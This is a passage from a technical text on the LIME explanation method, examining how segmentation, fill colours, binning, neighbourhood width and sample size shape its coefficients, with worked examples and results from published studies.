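By default, LIME divides an image into superpixels with the Quickshift algorithm. In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019), Schallner, Rabold and colleagues compared Quickshift with three other segmentation algorithms on biological images. The parts of the image that LIME picked out varied strongly with the algorithm, and Quickshift gave the poorest match to the areas a person had marked. The variation alone shows that the segments influence the result, though agreement with people doesn't measure faithfulness, as the previous section explained.

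In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories, and ran LIME on invoices, budgets and forms. They compared two superpixel algorithms, Quickshift and SLIC, with a plain grid, boxes around text found by a text-recognition program, and combinations of boxes and grid.

They measured seed stability as the rank correlation between repeated runs, and fidelity as $R^2$. For deletion, they masked the regions in black one by one, starting with the one LIME ranked highest, and averaged the network's score across these steps. Insertion reverses this by starting from a masked page and restoring the highest-ranked regions first.

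| Regions | Seed stability | $R^2$ | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| Text boxes and one background region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes and a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

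Telnoff and colleagues credit the better results to regions that follow the structure of a document, but that can't be the whole reason. The most stable explanations came from a 4 × 4 grid that ignores the structure, and text boxes combined with a fine grid were less stable than SLIC. The number of regions probably matters more for stability. With fewer regions, there are fewer coefficients to estimate from the same number of queries, and Telnoff and colleagues found that stability fell as the number of regions grew.

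The insertion score fell from 0.764 to 0.179 when the background was made an additional region that could be blacked out. When only the text boxes can be blacked out, the background presumably stays visible throughout, so the network always receives something that looks like a page. If so, part of the difference reflects how much the black fill disrupts the network rather than how well LIME ranked the regions.

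Many RVL-CDIP documents carry an identification code that gives away their category, and earlier studies had found that classifiers rely on these codes as a shortcut. Among 60 explanations that Telnoff and colleagues checked by hand, the version with text boxes ranked the code first in 15. For those 15 documents, the SLIC version ranked the code among its top five regions only five times, and in the other ten its average rank was about 39. This comparison favours text boxes because it starts from the documents where they had succeeded, but for most of these documents, an analyst reading the top of the SLIC list would still have missed a real flaw in the classifier.

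In *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) proved a result that helps explain how segments can hide a small detail. They took a model that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise, and filled removed segments with black. If the whole shape lies inside one segment, that segment gets a coefficient of 1 and the rest get 0. If the shape crosses $p$ segments, each gets about $1/2^{p-1}$ when the neighbourhood width is large. A shape spread over five segments therefore gives each a coefficient of only about 0.06, although removing any one of them switches the output from 1 to 0. The coefficients are equal even if one segment contains only a sliver of the shape.

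The factor of two comes from LIME's sampler, which keeps each segment with probability one half. A segment makes a difference only when all the other $p-1$ segments are present, which happens in a fraction $1/2^{p-1}$ of the altered images.

### Fill colours

An image network needs a value for every pixel, so something has to replace a removed segment. By default, LIME uses the segment's own mean colour. Sokol and Flach showed that this can remove little of the information the network uses. An Inception network classified a photograph as an Eskimo dog with a probability of 83%. When they replaced each segment except one with its own mean colour, the probability was still 77%. When they used black instead, it dropped to 9%.

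Filling each removed segment with its mean colour fails to hide the object, because the outlines between segments remain and a patchwork of flat colours can still look like a dog. Smaller segments make this worse, since a small patch is usually close to one colour already. Using a single fixed colour hides the outlines between removed segments, but that colour is neutral only if the network does not associate it with any class. For example, black fill would distort the explanation for a network that has learned to link black areas with night scenes.

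Garreau and Mardaoui worked out exactly how the fill enters the coefficients of a linear model. If the model multiplies each pixel value $\xi_u$ by a weight $\lambda_u$ and adds up the results, then LIME's coefficient for segment $J_j$ is, for a large number of altered images,

$$\beta_j = \sum_{u \in J_j} \lambda_u\,(\xi_u - \bar{\xi}_u)$$

where $\bar{\xi}_u$ is the fill value at that pixel. A segment that resembles its fill gets a coefficient near zero however much the model relies on it. Mean-colour fill has a particularly awkward consequence. If the model gives every pixel in a segment the same weight, the differences from the mean cancel out and the coefficient is exactly zero. A model that recognises daylight from the average brightness of the sky would get an explanation in which the sky doesn't matter.

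Large networks aren't linear, so Garreau and Mardaoui tested how well the formula still matches LIME on them. They replaced the weights $\lambda_u$ with the network's gradient, averaged along a straight path between the image and its filled version, and compared the five highest-ranked segments with LIME's. The overlap (shared segments as a fraction of all segments in either list) was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer on small images and 0.71 for one with 12 layers. On larger photographs, it was 0.43 for a network with 3.5 million parameters and 0.35 for Inception, which has 23.9 million. Choosing segments at random would give about 0.05. The formula therefore predicts LIME's top segments less well for bigger networks, but parameter count may not be the cause. Among the networks for small images, one with four layers and a million parameters had a higher overlap (0.81) than the 12-layer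 network, which had 550,000 parameters.

*LIMEcraft* (2021) lists other ways to alter an image, including blurring, adding noise, drawing replacement pixels from a conditional distribution, and pasting in part of another image. It also notes that such methods show where in the image something matters, but not whether it is the colour, the texture or the shape there. Before running LIME, one can replace all the segments at once and check the network's output. If the probability hardly moves, as with the dog, the fill has not removed the evidence and the coefficients will be close to meaningless. Running LIME with two or three different fills then shows which segments' ranks depend on the fill colour.

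### Words and phrases

Text is easier because most text classifiers accept inputs of any length, so the analyst can delete a word outright. The analyst must still choose whether repeated uses of a word count as one feature or several. By default, LIME deletes all occurrences of a word together, so it merges the two uses of "good" in "the food was good but the service was not good", although one should count in favour and the other against. The lime library has an option that treats each position as a separate feature and replaces the deleted word with a placeholder, which better suits any network that uses word order. But the placeholder is itself a fill, and a network that never saw it in training may react to it.

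Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's coefficients for text are sensible in two simple settings. One is a linear model of TF-IDF scores, which are high for words that are frequent in the text but rare in the whole collection. With a large neighbourhood width, LIME's coefficient for a word is about 1.36 times the product of the model's weight for the word and the word's TF-IDF score, and the coefficients of words the model doesn't use are close to zero. The factor is above 1 because the scores in each text are scaled to a fixed total length, so deleting some words raises the scores of the rest.

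The other setting is a model whose output depends on whether certain words are present. If the model outputs 1 only when $p$ particular words are all present, and the text is long and the width large, the formulas give each of these words a coefficient of about $6/((p+1)(p+2))$ and the other words almost nothing. For five words this is 0.14, more than twice the 0.06 for a shape spread over five image segments. The text sampler first draws how many words to delete, so it produces lightly altered inputs much more often than the image sampler does, and all five words survive together more often than all five segments.

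Mardaoui and Garreau call these explanations meaningful, and the important words do get the largest coefficients. But one of their examples shows that a word can have a positive coefficient without being a reason for the prediction in the ordinary sense. The model outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". For a long review that contains all three words, the formulas give "food" a coefficient of about 0.7 and the other two about 0.2 each. Deleting "about", "everything" or both from this review doesn't change the output, because "food" is enough. The coefficients of "about" and "everything" come entirely from altered reviews in which "food" is missing.

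The same questions arise at a larger scale with prompts for generative language models. A prompt may run to thousands of words, each query is expensive, and deleting half the words at random leaves something no user would type. Deleting whole sentences usually leaves readable text and gives far fewer features. The MExGen method begins with large units such as sentences and splits only the most important ones into smaller pieces, so a decisive word inside a low-ranked sentence never gets its own coefficient. Deletion can also change the task. Removing the instruction "answer in French", for example, makes the prompt a different request. A surrogate that treats this as a slightly altered version of the original will give the instruction a very large weight, which is correct but rarely what the analyst wanted to find out.

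### Table columns and the vanishing coefficients

For tabular data, LIME picks a bin at random for each column, with every bin equally likely. It then draws a value from a normal distribution truncated at the bin's edges. The interpretable feature indicates only whether the chosen bin contains the explained record's value.

Both steps lose information. The first makes all values in a bin identical, and the second merges all the bins except the one containing the instance being explained. Sokol and Flach stress the second loss because the boundary between two classes may run between bins that LIME has merged. If risk is high for low and high blood pressure but moderate in between, the surrogate cannot distinguish the two dangerous ends.

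Garreau and von Luxburg derived what this does to a linear model, the easiest possible case. If the model has weight $\lambda_j$ on column $j$, and each column has $p$ bins, then for a large number of altered records

$$\beta_j = \lambda_j\left(\tilde{\mu}_{j,b^*} - \frac{1}{p-1}\sum_{b \neq b^*}\tilde{\mu}_{j,b}\right)$$

where $\tilde{\mu}_{j,b}$ is the average sampled value in bin $b$ and $b^*$ is the explained record's bin. The coefficient is the model's weight times the gap between the average value in the record's own bin and the average over the other bins. The neighbourhood width does not appear in the formula.

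This gap can be zero. Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this with a linear model of ten columns, training data spread evenly between −10 and 10, and a record near the middle of every column. The coefficients were clearly different from zero with LIME's default of four bins, but all close to zero with five.

The arithmetic is short. Take a value of 1.

- With four bins, the bin averages are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. The value lies in the third bin, and the others average −0.83, so the gap is 2.5 + 0.83 = 3.33 and the coefficient is $3.33\lambda_j$.
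- With five bins, the averages are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. The value lies in the middle bin, and the others average 0, so the gap is 0 and the coefficient vanishes whatever $\lambda_j$ is.

LIME's coefficient measures whether being in the middle range raises the output compared with being somewhere else. High values raise the output and low values lower it, so on average being in the middle makes no difference, and zero is the correct coefficient. But a reader who sees a zero will conclude that the model ignores the column, and running more queries would only confirm the zero.

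An even number of bins avoids having one bin in the exact centre, but the coefficient's sign then flips as the value crosses zero. With four bins, a value of 1 gets $+3.33\lambda_j$ and a value of −1 gets $-3.33\lambda_j$. The sign shows whether the record's range is better or worse than the other ranges, not whether increasing the value would help. Kernel SHAP uses no bins and gives a linear model the coefficient $\lambda_j$ times the difference between the value and the average. This is also zero for a perfectly average record, but it changes gradually instead of in jumps.

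The model here is linear, so overparametrisation does not contribute to this failure. An analyst can detect the failure by running LIME again with one more bin per column, or with binning switched off. Sokol and Flach recommend using a decision tree to place the bin boundaries where the network's predictions change, rather than at the quartiles of the data.

### Combinations that never occur

LIME draws each column separately. Garreau and von Luxburg note that even if two columns are highly correlated in the training data, they are uncorrelated in the altered records. So the altered records may include 20-year-olds with 30 years of work experience.

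With many correlated columns, hardly any altered record is realistic. In an extreme case, where every real record falls in the same quartile on all ten columns, an altered record has a $(1/4)^9$ chance of doing the same. That is about four in a million, so 5,000 queries will most likely include no realistic record. Altered images and texts are just as unrealistic, with half the photograph grey or half the words missing.

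A network's outputs on such inputs depend on how it happens to extrapolate. Training constrains a network only where there is training data, and an overparametrised network has enough spare parameters to fit that data and do almost anything elsewhere. Two parameters are enough to show the problem. Suppose a table has two thermometer columns, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which always agree, and the correct output is simply the temperature. Both of these models are perfect on every real record:

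$$f_A = 51x_1 - 50x_2 \qquad\qquad f_B = -49x_1 + 50x_2$$

The task needs one parameter and each model has two, so the overparametrisation ratio is 2. A linear surrogate fitted to records whose thermometer readings are altered independently reproduces each model exactly. For $f_A$, the first thermometer appears to raise the output strongly and the second to lower it, while for $f_B$ the effects are reversed. Neither effect occurs on real data, where both models return the temperature. Standard training tends to find less extreme weights, but nothing in the data rules out the weights used here.

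This failure depends on both the explainer and the network. A model with only one parameter could not differ from the correct function in this way, and an explainer that used only real records would never reveal the difference.

However, unrealistic inputs are sometimes useful. The strange coefficients show that $f_A$ will fail badly if one thermometer breaks. An analyst looking for weaknesses in a network may want this information, but a patient asking why the network gave a certain prediction does not.

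### More realistic altered inputs

One remedy is to learn a model of the data and draw the altered inputs from it. MeLIME (Botari, Hvilshøj and colleagues, 2020) does this with density estimates or a generative network. CALIME (Cinquini and Guidotti, 2022) first tries to discover which columns cause which, then generates records that respect those relations. For photographs, *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) introduces LIME-G, which uses a generative network to fill each removed segment with plausible content and leaves the rest of LIME unchanged. LIME usually makes 1,000 altered images for each explanation, and the network has to fill in every one.

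The generator adds computing time and, more seriously, makes the explanation depend on a second model, so the reader can't tell whether a coefficient reflects the network or an error in the generator. Realistic replacements may also restore what the analyst meant to remove. If the analyst removes a dog's ear, a good generator will paint in another ear, the network's output will barely change, and the ear will get a coefficient near zero.

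In tabular data, keeping the altered records realistic makes it impossible to separate the effects of correlated columns. If every altered record has $x_1 = x_2$, then $f_A$ and $f_B$ give identical outputs, and a ridge regression assigns half the weight to each thermometer in both cases. The explanation is now stable and true of real data, but it no longer shows that the two models differ.

DLIME (Zafar and Khan, 2021) uses real records instead of generated ones. It sorts the training data into clusters, finds the cluster nearest to the explained record, and fits the surrogate to the network's outputs for the records in that cluster. It makes no random draws, so seed stability is perfect. However, the analyst needs access to the training data, which must contain enough records near the explained one. Maratea and Ferone warn that using only original data increases the risk of unreliable explanations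 where data is sparse. A linear surrogate for ten columns has 11 coefficients, including the intercept, so it needs at least 11 neighbours to determine them and many more to estimate them reliably. An unusual patient's explanation will be perfectly repeatable even if the nearest 50 records are too different from the patient to be useful.

LEMON (Collaris and colleagues, 2023) addresses a different weakness, which is that most of LIME's altered records are far from the explained one. In a table with ten columns and four bins each, an altered record lands in a different bin on 7.5 columns on average, and only about two records in 5,000 differ on two columns or fewer. LIME relies on distance weights to correct this, and by default the correction is slight, since a record that differs on all ten columns keeps about half its weight. LEMON draws its points directly from the region the analyst wants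 to describe, so no queries are wasted on distant ones. (GLIME, which the section on drawing enough samples covers, also changes where the samples come from.)

The analyst then has to choose the size of the region, in units that make sense for every column. The method also doesn't work for words, which can't be changed by small amounts, and it doesn't make the records realistic. In a small region around a record with both thermometers at 20 degrees, the two readings differ at nearly every point, so the surrogate for $f_A$ would still have coefficients of 51 and −50.

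## Setting the width of the neighbourhood

Once the analyst has made the altered inputs, the neighbourhood width determines how much weight each one gets in the fit. Most people leave the width at its default, although changing it can reverse the sign of a coefficient. To separate this effect from random variation in the sample, the analyst can consider the coefficients the surrogate would have with an unlimited number of altered inputs.

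### The kernel and its defaults

The lime library gives an altered input at distance $D$ from the original the weight

$$\pi = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

where $\nu$ is the width. An altered input one width away keeps 61% of its weight, and one three widths away keeps about 1%.

Authors write this kernel in different ways, so widths from different papers can be compared only after conversion. The formula in the 2016 LIME paper has no 2 in the denominator, so its $\sigma$ is about $1.41\nu$. *OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) divides $D^2$ by the width rather than its square, so its width of 0.3 corresponds to $\nu = 0.39$.

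For text and images, the library uses the cosine distance between rows of ones and zeros, which runs from 0 to 1. The default width is 0.25. The text version multiplies the distance and the width by 100, so the setting appears as 25. For binned tables, $D^2$ is the number of columns whose values have moved to a different bin, so each changed column multiplies the weight by the same factor, $w = e^{-1/(2\nu^2)}$.

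The default width for tables grows with the number of columns $d$, but published descriptions of it disagree. The library's documentation gives $0.75\sqrt{d}$. Garreau and von Luxburg give $0.75d$ in their first paper on LIME and $\sqrt{0.75d}$ in their second, while Kopper, in *LIME and Neighborhood*, gives $\sqrt{d}$ for the R version. With ten columns, these formulas give widths of 2.4, 7.5, 2.7 and 3.2, and a record that differs from the original in every column keeps 41%, 91%, 51% and 61% of its weight, respectively. To make an explanation reproducible, users should set the width explicitly and state the formula.

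### One function, two slopes

For example, the black box $f(x) = x + 0.05\sin(100x)$ is a straight line with a small ripple. The ripple never moves the output by more than 0.05, but it is so steep that the slope of $f$ varies between −4 and 6.

Suppose the analyst draws altered values from a normal distribution centred on $x_0$ with standard deviation $s$, and fits a line by ordinary least squares. (Values spread evenly over a wide range and weighted by the kernel above would give the same line, with $s = \nu$.) With unlimited draws, the slope of the fitted line is the average slope of the function over the neighbourhood:

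$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(a, f(a))}{s^2} = \mathbb{E}[f'(a)] = 1 + 5\,e^{-(100s)^2/2}\cos(100x_0)$$

Here $a$ is a random altered value.

| $s$ | Slope at $x_0 = 0$ | $R^2$ at $x_0 = 0$ | Slope at $x_0 = 0.0314$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5.98 | 1.00 | −3.98 |
| 0.01 | 4.03 | 0.91 | −2.03 |
| 0.02 | 1.68 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each ripple is about 0.063 long. The narrowest neighbourhood lies on one side of a single ripple, while the wide ones cover several ripples, whose ups and downs cancel.

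At $x_0 = 0$, two almost perfect fits have slopes of 6 and 1. Both are correct, the first for a rise in $x$ of 0.001 and the second for a rise of 0.5. $R^2$ is high for both, so it can't be used to choose between them. As the neighbourhood widens, $R^2$ falls to about 0.43. It then recovers because the error due to the ripple stops growing while the variation due to the straight line keeps growing.

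This function has only three constants, so an explanation can depend on the width even when the model is not overparametrised. Extra parameters could make the problem worse, though. An accuracy test that tolerates errors of 0.05 cannot distinguish $f$ from the line $x$, so a network could learn such ripples in training without anyone noticing. The smoothness measurements on large image networks suggest that size alone doesn't produce ripples, but only a check around the explained input can rule them out.

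### Surrogates as averaged gradients

The same averaging happens with other functions and with many features. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) analysed C-LIME, a simplified LIME. It uses the original columns without bins, draws altered inputs from a normal distribution centred on the explained input, weights them equally and applies no penalty. They proved that, with unlimited draws, its coefficients equal the output of SmoothGrad, which averages the network's gradient over many noisy copies of the input. The proof uses Stein's lemma, which states that the covariance between a normal variable and a function of it equals the variable's variance times the function's average slope. C-LIME can therefore estimate SmoothGrad's result from the network's outputs, without access to its gradients.

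In a ReLU network, the surrogate's coefficients are an average of the slopes of the linear regions, weighted by the share of altered inputs that land in each region. The width hardly matters if neighbouring regions have similar slopes, but if their slopes differ, the surrogate can have a slope that the network has nowhere. For the function $|x|$ at zero, the average slope is 0 at every width, although the function's slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero.

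Averaging over a wide neighbourhood also improves input stability. Agarwal and colleagues proved a limit on how fast the explanation can change as the input moves. The limit is proportional to the network's steepest slope divided by $s$, so doubling the width halves it. (They give the constant of proportionality as one half, which is slightly too small. At $s = 0.01$, the fitted slope in the ripple example changes at a rate of up to 303, and their limit is 300.)

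In their experiments, however, C-LIME needed fewer draws to reach stable explanations when $s$ was smaller. The networks had only ten units in each hidden layer, so they probably had no fine ripples to affect a surrogate fitted in a narrow neighbourhood. A wide neighbourhood makes explanations more stable but loses local detail. In the ripple example, the inputs 0 and 0.0314 get the same explanation at $s = 0.05$ only because the surrogate no longer shows that $f$ rises at one and falls at the other.

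### How "good" changes sign

In the two-word example, equal weights gave "good" a coefficient of +0.1, the average of its effect without "not" (+0.4) and its effect with "not" (−0.2). Suppose instead that each removed word multiplies a version's weight by $w$, as each changed column does in a table. The full text then has weight 1, each one-word version has weight $w$, and the empty text has weight $w^2$.

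Under these weights, "not" is present in a share $1/(1+w)$ of the total, so the coefficient of "good" is

$$0.4 - \frac{0.6}{1+w}$$

and the coefficient of "not" is $-0.6/(1+w)$.

| $w$ | Width $\nu$ | "good" | "not" | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unlimited | +0.10 | −0.30 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.00 | −0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | −0.10 | −0.50 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | −0.15 | −0.55 | 0.91 |

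The coefficient of "good" passes through zero at $w = 0.5$. As $w$ approaches zero, the two coefficients approach −0.2 and −0.6, which are the effects of adding each word when the other is already present. A narrow neighbourhood therefore shows what each word does in this text, which is the answer most readers expect. The default width for tabular data, $0.75\sqrt{d}$, would be 1.06 for two features, which makes $w$ about 0.64 and leaves "good" with a small positive coefficient.

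Here $R^2$ rises as the width shrinks, and a better fit goes with a more useful explanation. In the ripple example, $R^2$ was as high for the widest neighbourhood as for the narrowest. An analyst who has only the $R^2$ values for a few widths can't tell which situation applies.

### Coefficients that vanish

A poor choice of width can remove a feature from the explanation. In their first paper on LIME, Garreau and von Luxburg studied linear models with binned columns, but weighted the altered records by ordinary distance in the original columns. With enough samples, each coefficient is the model's partial derivative (the rate at which the output changes with that column) times a factor that depends on the width and on where the record lies in its bin. For the model $10x_1 - 10x_2$ on a table with ten columns and a width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, with zeros for the eight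 unused columns. The explanation identified the right columns but made two equally strong effects look unequal. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient of $x_2$ fell to zero, while that of $x_1$ did not.

Their condition for a vanishing coefficient can be rewritten as

$$\nu^2 = \sigma^2\,\frac{\xi - m}{m - \mu}$$

where $\xi$ is the record's value in the column, $m$ is the midpoint of its bin, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the sampled values. The coefficient compares the weighted average of the column inside the bin with the average outside it. Weighting by distance shifts the centre of the sample towards the record, and at this particular width the centre falls exactly on the bin's midpoint, which makes the two averages equal.

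For example, if the sampled values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a record's value of 0.5 falls in the bin from 0 to 0.67. The bin's midpoint is 0.34, so the coefficient is zero at a width of 0.69. At smaller widths the coefficient has the opposite sign to the model's own weight, because most of the altered values outside the bin that still count lie just above it.

The library's own kernel counts changed bins instead of measuring distance. With this kernel, the coefficients in an explanation of a linear model do not depend on the width, so no width can cancel them. The width can still matter for nonlinear models. When Garreau and von Luxburg explained a kernel regressor (a smooth nonlinear model) trained on wine data, one coefficient changed sign as the width varied.

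They also write that every coefficient goes to zero as the width does. Without a penalty, this can't be true in general, because it contradicts their own result for linear models and because the coefficients for "not good" approach −0.2 and −0.6. The more likely cause is the ridge penalty, which their experiments kept at its default. At small widths, nearly every altered input has negligible weight, so the penalty outweighs the data and pulls the coefficients to zero. Visani and colleagues found severe distortion of this kind and argue that LIME doesn't need the penalty. Ridge regression is meant for noisy data, and the network's outputs contain no noise.

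In the ripple example, suppose the analyst draws 5,000 values from a standard normal distribution and weights them with a width of 0.001. The weights add up to about 5, and the default penalty of 1 reduces the slope from 5.98 to about 0.00003. An analyst who tries narrow widths should therefore switch the penalty off first.

### Different explainers, different neighbourhoods

The width is one of several choices that define a local surrogate. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) showed that eight common explainers all fit a linear surrogate to the network. They differ in which altered inputs they use and in whether the surrogate has to match the network's outputs or its gradients.

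| Explainer | Altered inputs | Surrogate matches |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Input plus normal noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Input plus normal noise | Gradients |
| Vanilla Gradients | Input plus noise that shrinks to nothing | Gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | Input multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient × Input | Input multiplied by a number close to 1 | Gradients |
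| LIME | Features switched on and off, with LIME's weights | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | Features switched on and off, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One feature switched at a time | Outputs |

Kernel SHAP has no width to set, but its weights also define a neighbourhood, and "good" still received a misleading positive coefficient with these weights.

Han and colleagues also proved a "no free lunch" theorem. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least as big as the smallest worst-case error that any surrogate of its type could achieve over all inputs. For "not good", every weighted sum is off by at least 0.15 on at least one of the four scores. The narrowest surrogate matches the full text and both single words exactly, but predicts 1.1 for the empty text, whose score is 0.5.

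The proof finds an input where the explanation fails and builds a neighbourhood that contains it. That input may be far from any the analyst cares about, so the theorem is no reason to distrust an explanation within its own neighbourhood. It does mean that the "best explanation" is undefined until the analyst specifies which inputs it should cover. The theorem does not apply to a linear network, because one surrogate can be exact everywhere.

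The choice of neighbourhood also determines which explainer does best in a comparison. Han and colleagues explained 100 predictions of a network with three hidden layers that predicted life expectancy from 20 columns of data about countries. They then altered the features that each explainer had ranked lowest, because features that a good explainer ranks as unimportant should hardly affect the output. LIME, Kernel SHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best when they set those features to zero, but SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best when they added normal noise instead. An analyst who compares widths by testing them on altered inputs will likewise tend to favour the width that best matches the alterations.

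Some explainers disagree whatever the width, because they measure different quantities. For a linear model that multiplies a column by 3, methods that add noise return 3. Methods that switch features on and off return 3 times the record's value, which is the effect of setting the column to zero.

Changing the width also cannot reveal behaviour that the altered inputs never reach. If the analyst explains the ripple function at $x_0 = 0.0314$ by switching $x$ on and off, they can query the function only at 0 and 0.0314. The ripple is almost exactly zero at both, so the surrogate gives $x$ an effect of 0.0314, as it would for a straight line without the ripple. Han and colleagues give a similar example with sine waves and conclude that on-off features are unreliable for continuous data.

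### Rules for choosing a width

The simplest rule is to keep the default width or use a wider one. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest this for tables because it avoids the narrow widths at which coefficients shrink and change sign. They acknowledge that when the default is large, the width becomes redundant, because the analyst could give every altered record a weight of 1. The result is then a broad average over everything the sampler produces, which gives the wrong sign for "not good".

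OptiLIME, the method of Visani and colleagues, looks for the largest width that still reaches a target $R^2$ chosen by the analyst. Widening the neighbourhood makes the coefficients more stable but worsens the fit, so this width is meant to give as much stability as the target allows. The program tries some widths at random, then uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new width to try based on earlier results, to find the one at which $R^2$ equals the target.

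The search for a width was tested on a medical dataset of 14,407 people with 79 features. The surrogates explained a model of the risk of death and had a target $R^2$ of 0.9. For a person aged 65, the surrogate put the effect of one more year of age at 3.56 points of risk, and for a person aged 49 at 0.79. The surrogate for the younger person needed a narrower neighbourhood to reach the target, which made the explanation less stable. Each search took about two minutes on a laptop.

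The rule assumes that $R^2$ falls steadily as the width grows, but it need not, because $R^2$ compares the error with the total variation in the outputs, and both grow with the width. Visani and colleagues support the assumption with Taylor's theorem, which says that a straight-line approximation can get worse with distance, and with a one-dimensional toy example in which $R^2$ did fall steadily. In the ripple example at $x_0 = 0$, however, $R^2$ equals 0.9 at two widths, about 0.010, where the slope is 3.9, and about 0.106, where it is 1.0. OptiLIME's search scores these two widths equally, so it could settle on either.

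Kopper recommends almost the opposite, which is to use the smallest width at which the coefficients are stable from one run to the next. He first tested a random forest fitted to a wave-shaped relationship. For one point on the curve, a width of 0.08 gave the correct local slope of −4.5, while a width of 2 gave +0.64. In his second test, one feature had a slope of 5 up to a threshold and no effect beyond it. Widths between about 0.1 and 0.7 recovered the local slope, smaller ones gave erratic coefficients, and larger ones moved the estimate towards the overall average slope of 2.5.

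Kopper's rule was harder to apply to real data. He explained a random forest's predictions of daily bicycle hires in Washington, D.C., at widths from nearly 0 to 20, and recorded how often each feature appeared among the top three. For some days, a range of widths gave a stable local explanation, in one case from 0.5 to 1. For others, the features kept changing at small widths and then settled on the ones that matter most across the whole dataset, so no width gave an explanation that was both local and stable.

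The smallest stable width also depends on how many queries the analyst can make, since more samples make narrower neighbourhoods stable. With unlimited samples every width is stable, and the rule shrinks the neighbourhood towards a single point. In the ripple example it would then return a slope of 6, while OptiLIME returns 1 if it finds the larger of its two widths. Both rules are reasonable, and they disagree because neither takes the purpose of the explanation into account.

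Six years after OptiLIME, *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) still describes tuning the width as challenging, particularly with many features. It gives the example of a model that uses columns 1 and 2 when column 6 is below zero, and columns 3 and 4 otherwise. For a record with column 6 below zero, columns 3 and 4 do not affect the prediction, but the explanation gives them weight because some of the altered records have column 6 above zero.

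A narrower width reduces this leak but does not eliminate it. If altered records switch column 6 half the time, and each change multiplies a record's weight by $w$, records on the wrong side carry a share $w/(1+w)$ of the total weight. That share is half at an unlimited width, where $w = 1$, and 9% at $w = 0.1$.

Amoukou and Brunel propose replacing the neighbourhood with regions of records for which the same columns matter. Their method, R-LOCO, finds these regions by comparing a model trained on all the columns with models that each leave one out. It needs labelled data, and it measures how much a column helps to predict the correct answer, which may differ from how a particular network uses that column.

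### Reporting a range of widths

Where possible, the analyst should choose the width to fit the reader's question. When a doctor asks what would happen if a patient's blood pressure fell by 10 points, the neighbourhood should consist mostly of changes about that size. Often there is no such question, or nobody can translate it into a distance over 30 words or 80 columns. The analyst should then report explanations for a range of widths.

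Trying several widths takes little extra computation with LIME. Its altered inputs do not depend on the width, so the analyst can query the network once and repeat only the regression. The range could start with equal weights and shrink in steps, for example with $w$ at 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. It should stop when so few altered inputs carry most of the weight that the coefficients are unreliable. Methods that draw their samples from the neighbourhood itself, such as C-LIME, need new queries for each width.

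The report should give the $R^2$ at each width and, for every feature, the lowest and highest coefficient and any width at which the sign changes. For "not good", it would show that "not" lowers the score at every width, with a coefficient between −0.3 and −0.6, while "good" lowers the score at widths below 0.85 and raises it at widths above that. The sign change is a sign that the effect of "good" depends on the other word, which a reader could not learn from any single line in the table of coefficients.

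A coefficient that keeps its sign at every width the analyst tried is safer to quote, but only for those widths. In the ripple example at $x_0 = 0.0314$, the slope would have been positive throughout a range that started at $s = 0.02$.

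## Drawing enough samples

With the features and kernel width fixed, LIME's surrogate converges to a single limit as the number of altered inputs grows. A real run draws only a few thousand, so its surrogate approximates that limit. The closer the approximation, the less the surrogate varies between random seeds. The analyst can estimate how close it is from a single run.

### The standard error of a coefficient

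Since the network's outputs contain no noise, the variation between runs comes from the surrogate's misfit. If the network were exactly a weighted sum of the interpretable features, almost any draw would give the same coefficients, provided the penalty is off. Otherwise each draw contains a different mix of points above and below the surrogate, and the coefficients shift with the mix. For one feature and equally weighted altered inputs, the typical size of the shift is about

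$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_r^2}{n\,s^2}}$$

where $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance of the residuals (the gaps between network and surrogate), $n$ is the number of altered inputs and $s^2$ is the variance of the altered values. Halving the error takes four times as many queries.

For the ripple function $f(x) = x + 0.05\sin(100x)$ at $x_0 = 0$ and $s = 0.02$, the surrogate's slope is 1.68 and the residual variance is about 0.00107. The slope's standard error is therefore 0.16 with 100 altered values and 0.023 with 5,000.

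These figures are somewhat too low. The formula assumes that the misfit is equally large throughout the neighbourhood, but here it is larger towards the edges, where a point has the most influence on the slope. Allowing for this gives standard errors of about 0.23 and 0.033. A 95% interval based on the simple formula would contain the slope of 1.68 only about 83% of the time.

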